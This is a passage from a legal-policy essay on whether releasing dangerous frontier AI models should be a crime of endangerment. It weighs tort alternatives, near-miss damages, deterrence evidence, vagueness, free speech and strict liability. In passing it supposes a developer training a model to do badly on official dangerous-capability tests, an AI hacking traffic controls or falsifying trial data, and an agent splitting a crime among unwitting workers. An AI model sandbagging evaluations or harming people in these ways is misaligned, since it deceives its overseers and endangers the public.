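In *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, Duff takes a middle position. He accepts that a death should make some difference to the sentence, because a driver who has killed somebody has more to answer for than one who nearly did. But he thinks the difference should be much smaller than it was in British law when he wrote. Careless driving then carried at most a fine, but up to five years in prison if it killed someone.

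Duff's reasoning builds on his distinction between attacks and endangerment. When an attack fails, it makes sense to ask whether the attacker deserves a lighter sentence, but a reckless driver who hits nobody has not failed at anything. Duff therefore thinks courts should start with the sentence for the dangerous conduct and ask whether to increase it if the conduct causes harm. On this view, the second company has fully committed the basic wrong. The Model Penal Code's penalties for reckless killing and reckless endangerment differ by much more than Duff's argument supports.

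In *Overcriminalization* (2008), Douglas Husak argues that American legislatures have created far too many crimes, and that anyone who proposes another must justify it. He would accept a crime of risk only if the risk is substantial, the ban would reduce it, and the harm is serious enough that the state could punish someone for causing it deliberately. The defendant must also be culpable with regard to that harm, and not merely have broken a rule.

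A pathogen release easily meets the requirement of serious harm, and the company's test report is good evidence of culpability. It is less clear that a ban would reduce the risk. If a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model, punishing an American company may protect nobody. A prosecutor could reply that each additional model gives an attacker another chance to find one with weak safeguards, but she would need evidence of this.

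The argument from luck also leaves out harm's value as evidence. An epidemic proves that the first company's model was dangerous, but the second company's test report could be wrong.

### Whether risk is itself a harm

Many liberals think the state should punish only conduct that harms other people. Endangerment fits this principle if being at risk is itself a harm, a view the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein has defended. According to Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, her reasoning is that people generally do not want others to put them at risk, so someone who does this frustrates their desire and leaves them worse off.

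Bowen disagrees, and gives the example of a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. She points the gun at the housemate and pulls the trigger once, but no bullet fires. Everyone should agree that her conduct matters morally. If the housemate finds out, she may be frightened and buy a lock for her door, but those harms come from finding out. Bowen concludes that risk is either never harmful in itself or harmful only in a small range of cases, so its moral importance must have another source.

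Like the sleeping housemate, most people whom the pathogen model endangers know nothing about the release, and a week later their lives are the same as before. This is also a reason to doubt that they should be able to sue. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that risk alone does not set back a person's interests and that courts should not award compensation for it. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, similarly argues that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least for risks that experts calculate from how often a harm occurs.

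A legislature could, however, punish people for creating a risk without counting exposure to that risk as a harm. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) distinguishes two ideas that people call the "harm principle". The first is that the state has good reason to punish harmful conduct. The second is that it has good reason to punish conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm. Speed limits satisfy the second principle even though some people who break them endanger nobody. A ban on dangerous releases could be justified in the same way, as a means of preventing epidemics.

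The second principle could justify many laws, since legislators can connate almost any activity with some eventual harm. Duff and Marshall therefore treat prevention as a reason to regulate, but not as enough reason to punish. In their view, a legislature should make it a crime to break the regulation only if doing so is wrong. For AI, legislators would first decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs, and then make it a crime for developers to culpably release one without them. That approach resembles the pollution offences more than reckless endangerment.

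### Harm that depends on another person's crime

Andreas von Hirsch raised a different objection in a 1996 essay on "remote" harms. He argued that even if one person's conduct makes another person's crime more likely, it may be unfair to hold the first responsible for what the second freely chooses to do. For blame to be fair, the first person needs to have involved himself in that choice, for example by encouraging it. A shop that sells kitchen knives has not done this, even if a customer later stabs someone.

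A company is involved in a customer's choice to kill people if it keeps answering his questions about pathogens after he has announced his plan. Publishing a model's weights for everyone is arguably more like running the knife shop. Von Hirsch's objection is about fairness, so it applies even when a prosecutor does not have to prove that the company caused a death.

The best reply is that some things are so dangerous that anyone who handles them has a duty to keep them from criminals. American federal law makes it a crime to transfer certain pathogens to someone the sender knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. The sender can go to prison for up to five years even if the recipient never uses them. Few people would call this unfair merely because a terrorist would have to decide to use the pathogens.

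The comparison between germs and a model with many ordinary uses is strongest when the company can remove the dangerous ability or restrict access to it without losing most of the model's other benefits.

### When damages do not deter

The usual alternative to a new crime is to let victims sue. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think the prospect of paying damages can encourage developers to be careful, particularly while there is little regulation. But they think tort law should supplement regulation rather than replace it. Victims may be unable to trace an injury to a particular developer, and a lawsuit can take years. Some judges also refuse to impose liability they see as enormous or indeterminate.

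For the worst disasters, the main problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion, and the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected cost to society is $5 billion. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is $500 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be worth the money to society, but a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

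If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The executives would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful regardless of the law. That reason may be too weak if they think the danger is remote or expect a rival to take the same risk anyway.

Before a disaster, tort law usually offers even less. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, observe that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of a tort claim. An endangerment offence would let the state act earlier. Smaller penalties would also be useful, because courts could impose them for every dangerous release, not only for the rare one that ends in disaster. In the example, a fine of $5 billion would match the expected cost to society, and the company could afford it.

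That calculation assumes that every dangerous release leads to a conviction. If only one in five did, the fine would have to be $25 billion to have the same effect. Actual fines for reckless endangerment are far below both figures, so any deterrence would come mainly from executives' fear of prison and a criminal record.

### Weil's near-miss damages

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way for civil courts to deter disasters that a company could never pay for. If an AI system caused a small harm when it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would have to compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages for the much larger risk it took.

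In the simplest version of the calculation, a release creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss that the company could not pay, so the expected loss is $10 million. There is also a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. If the court awards $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company's expected payment before the release is $10 million, equal to the expected loss it imposes on everyone else.

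Weil's proposal would not require proof that anyone at the company was malicious or reckless. It would also give victims a strong reason to sue, so enforcement would not depend on a willing prosecutor. He would combine it with compulsory insurance so that companies could pay large awards.

Existing law is a serious obstacle. American states generally allow punitive damages only for malicious, reckless or similarly bad conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the small accident in the example caused $100,000 of damage, a $1 billion award would be 10,000 times the compensation. Legislators could relax the states' requirements but not the constitutional limit.

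Weil's approach might suit cases like the Hugging Face breach, in which a victim suffered a fairly limited loss and the incident revealed a larger danger. It does not suit the pathogen release, because nobody has suffered even a small injury and so no one can bring the lawsuit in which a court would consider the risk. Near-miss damages could therefore replace an endangerment offence only for dangers that produce smaller accidents first, and a skilled terrorist might cause none before an attack.

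### What is known about deterring companies

Criminal penalties will prevent disasters only if companies respond to them. In 2016 the criminologist Natalie Schell-Busey and three colleagues published a systematic review that statistically combined the results of earlier studies on how laws, punishments and regulators' actions affect corporate crime. The studies covered crimes by individuals within companies as well as by companies themselves.

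Combining several measures reduced offending at both levels. Of the measures studied separately, only regulatory policies, such as inspections, had a statistically reliable effect, and its size varied between studies. The review found no reliable evidence that new laws or punishments work on their own.

The review does not prove that punishment is useless, because courts convict large companies so rarely that its effects are hard to measure. Many corporate offences are also much more common than AI disasters, so a regulator can see whether they become less frequent. Still, the review gives little support for creating an endangerment crime and leaving the rest to prosecutors. It fits better with regular inspections of AI laboratories, with criminal charges available for the worst cases.

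The threat of punishment might deter AI executives more than most managers, because a small number of people deliberately decide whether to release a frontier model, and they usually have access to lawyers and test reports. But an executive who expects a model to earn billions may not worry much about a misdemeanor. One who believes that a less careful rival will otherwise win the race may even think it right to take the risk.

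### The comparison with drunk driving

The economist Dean Baker argues for criminal liability in a September 2026 column for Common Dreams. He compares companies that test AI without proper safeguards to drunk drivers, whom courts jail because they greatly increase the chance of an accident. He would like sensible regulation but does not trust the Trump administration to provide it, and he expects state prosecutors to have plenty of opportunities to act.

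Most of Baker's examples involve harm that has already happened. In one, an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. In another, it falsifies clinical trial data and regulators approve a dangerous drug. The comparison with drunk driving would also justify criminalizing a dangerous release before it harms anyone, because a drunk driver is guilty even if he gets home safely.

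Drink-driving law is easy to enforce partly because it often relies on a measured limit, which in most American states is a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent. Researchers had compared the alcohol levels of drivers who crashed with those of other drivers on the same roads, so legislators knew that a driver at that level is at least twice as likely to crash as a sober one. Police can measure alcohol quickly and cheaply. And because people have no good reason to drive drunk, a strict limit does society very little harm.

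It is hard to find an equivalent of a driver's blood alcohol level for an AI model. The computing power used to train a model is fairly easy to measure, but it is more like the size of the car's engine. A score on a test of dangerous biological skills would be closer. However, the same model can score much higher if testers give it better tools or train it further, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the official test. Researchers also cannot compare scores with the number of attacks, as they did with alcohol and crashes, because there have been too few attacks to study.

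A workable limit would probably need two measurements, one of the model's abilities and one of its safeguards. A law might forbid releasing a model that helps untrained volunteers complete most of the steps in making a pathogen if expert testers can also defeat its filter within a week. Both thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the blood alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent for drivers. For open weights, the law would have to assume that users can remove the filter.

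Fissell (2014) reports in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law* that the usual defence of laws that cover harmless people is that individuals are bad at judging their own cases. This defence is convincing for drunk drivers, because alcohol impairs their judgment. It is less convincing for AI developers, who usually know more about their models than legislators do. But developers are not neutral judges, since they may stand to make a lot of money if they decide that a model is safe.

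Drink-driving law sets a measured limit, but prosecutors can often also charge a driver who is visibly impaired by alcohol, whatever the reading. An AI law could likewise back up a fixed limit with a recklessness offence for dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure.

### Fair notice and vague laws

With a measured limit, developers would also know what they must not do. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials no real standard for enforcing it. A developer would probably argue that "substantial risk" fails this test.

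The most relevant case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, and prosecutors wanted a longer sentence under a federal statute that imposed at least 15 years on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another", and one of Johnson's earlier crimes was possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

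The Supreme Court held that this wording was unconstitutionally vague. Judges had to imagine the ordinary way in which people commit Johnson's offence and decide whether that imaginary case was risky enough, rather than ask whether his own conduct had been dangerous. But Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, said the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct".

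Reckless endangerment is a law of that kind, so *Johnson* is more helpful to prosecutors than its result suggests. A jury would consider what a particular company did, using evidence about its model and safeguards. The jurors would have to imagine what users might do next, just as jurors in a dangerous driving case have to imagine the traffic that might have come round the corner. The vagueness argument is stronger against a ban on systems that "could lead to" superintelligence, because a jury would have to make predictions about systems that do not exist.

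A law can be clear enough to satisfy the Constitution and still leave engineers unsure what it prohibits, which is Robinson's complaint about recklessness. Legislators could let developers ask for an official opinion before releasing a model. The US Justice Department already offers such opinions on foreign bribery. A company can describe a planned deal and ask whether the department would regard it as illegal. Under a similar scheme for AI, a developer that had described its test results honestly could rely on a favourable answer.

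### Free speech and published weights

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States, could be a bigger obstacle than vagueness. It might cover weights because people publish them online much as they publish text, and language models produce text. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to build a model, but not the weights. Engineers write, read and discuss training code, but they don't discuss a model's trillions of individual parameters, which work more like instructions to a machine.

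Those who argue that software is speech rely mainly on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without a government licence. The courts treated his source code, which programmers can read, as expression. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that a computer runs. Its decision is also not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

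The developer's best reply is that a language model's function is to produce language, so a law against models that can explain how to make a pathogen seems to target particular words, even if the weights are not speech. A court that agreed would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving material support to terrorist groups, even when the support consisted of training in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could apply to models that help people make biological weapons, but they also think some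 courts might find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract.

Publishing weights is harder to treat as support for terrorism than the conduct in *Holder*. The plaintiffs in *Holder* knew which groups they wanted to help, while a company that publishes weights does not know who will download them.

The government would have an easier case if a court decided that the law targeted what software does rather than the ideas it expresses. Judges have already allowed some prosecutions on this basis. One upheld a criminal law against software that breaks copy protection. Another refused to dismiss an indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although the engineer argued that code is speech.

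Mark and Scher focus mainly on licensing, which would require a developer to get approval before a release. If weights count as speech, a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court. They warn that an outright prohibition might face the even stricter rule for orders that forbid publication in advance, which requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge issued such an order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

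An ordinary endangerment offence does not require anyone to get permission before publishing, so courts would probably not treat it as an advance ban. But a developer unsure about the law might withhold a harmless model for fear of prosecution. Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting the offence to distributing or operating a dangerous model. The law should make clear that scientists commit no crime by publishing research about how models work or warning the public that a model is dangerous.

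### The incentive not to test

A recklessness offence may also discourage companies from testing their models. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a test will reveal a serious danger. If it does, she will have to delay a profitable launch or risk prosecution, but if she never orders the test, she can launch on time and say she did not know about the danger. Dangers would then be less likely to be found and fixed, so the offence could make some releases more dangerous.

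Prosecutors can already argue that a company deliberately avoided the truth, but that is hard to prove when the company had no particular suspicion. A more reliable solution is to make it an offence to release a powerful model without testing whether it can help someone make a pathogen. A company would then gain nothing by remaining ignorant. Similarly, drug companies cannot lawfully sell a new medicine without evidence from trials.

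A company could still do the required tests badly, or refuse to do any others. Independent testers would help with the first problem. The second is harder, because the company's own researchers may be the only people who suspect a new danger, and a regulator cannot require a test that nobody outside the company has thought of.

Legislators could therefore also protect companies that report what they find. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Similarly, the Environmental Protection Agency generally does not recommend criminal charges against companies that discover their own violations, report them within 21 days and correct them. It makes an exception for violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment.

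The equivalent exception for AI would exclude many of the most important reports. But it would be absurd to excuse a company that reported a dangerous model and then released it days later. The law could instead protect testing and reporting, as long as the company withheld the model until it had dealt with the danger. If the company released the model before then, prosecutors could use the report as evidence.

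Employees also need protection, because the engineers who discover a danger often don't decide whether to release the model. California's 2025 transparency law protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Without such a rule, an executive who wanted to stay ignorant could punish anyone who tried to tell her about a risk.

### Strict liability and general-purpose tools

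Strict liability would remove the advantage of ignorance, because a company could be guilty whatever its executives knew. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Krook is particularly worried about AI agents that hire people online to do physical tasks. An agent might divide a crime among several workers, none of whom knows the whole plan. If the agent's user had asked only for something legal, no human might have had a guilty intention.

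Duff notes that strict liability is at least possible for endangerment, because a person can endanger others without realising it. But if guilt should depend on fault, Duff thinks recklessness is the natural standard. Alexander and Ferzan would go further and say that a company's executives deserve no punishment for a risk they did not know they were taking.

Civil courts already impose strict liability for some unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, although courts are reluctant to add activities to the list. Courts also typically do not apply this rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control, which would limit its use after an open-weight release. Even where the rule applies, paying compensation does not carry the same blame as a criminal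 conviction.

For many regulatory offences, Canadian courts let a defendant avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care, a compromise much like the one in Britain's workplace safety law. A company that had never tested its model would find this difficult to prove. If the maximum penalty were a fine, the offence could apply to careless companies without sending people to prison for honest mistakes.

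The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objects to holding developers responsible for misuse at all. He argues that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or calculator can (quoted in Willison 2024). If developers were held responsible, he says, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could in practice create such tools. Like Andrew Ng and other opponents of SB 1047, he would instead regulate high-risk uses, for example in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

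This is a strong objection to punishing a developer for every harmful use of its model, since no amount of care could prevent them all. It is weaker against an offence of taking an unreasonable risk, because a developer can avoid unreasonable risks without making its model perfectly safe. The comparison with a calculator also stops being useful once tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Rules for hospitals and power companies would not stop a terrorist from using that model at home.

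Howard's concern about small developers is harder to dismiss. A university group or a start-up may be unable to afford the biological experts, independent testers and lawyers that a large company can. A legislature could exempt most small developers by limiting the offence to models above a set level of dangerous capability. It could not safely exempt them all, because a small group can take a powerful open-weight model and train it to be more dangerous for a fraction of what the original model cost to develop.
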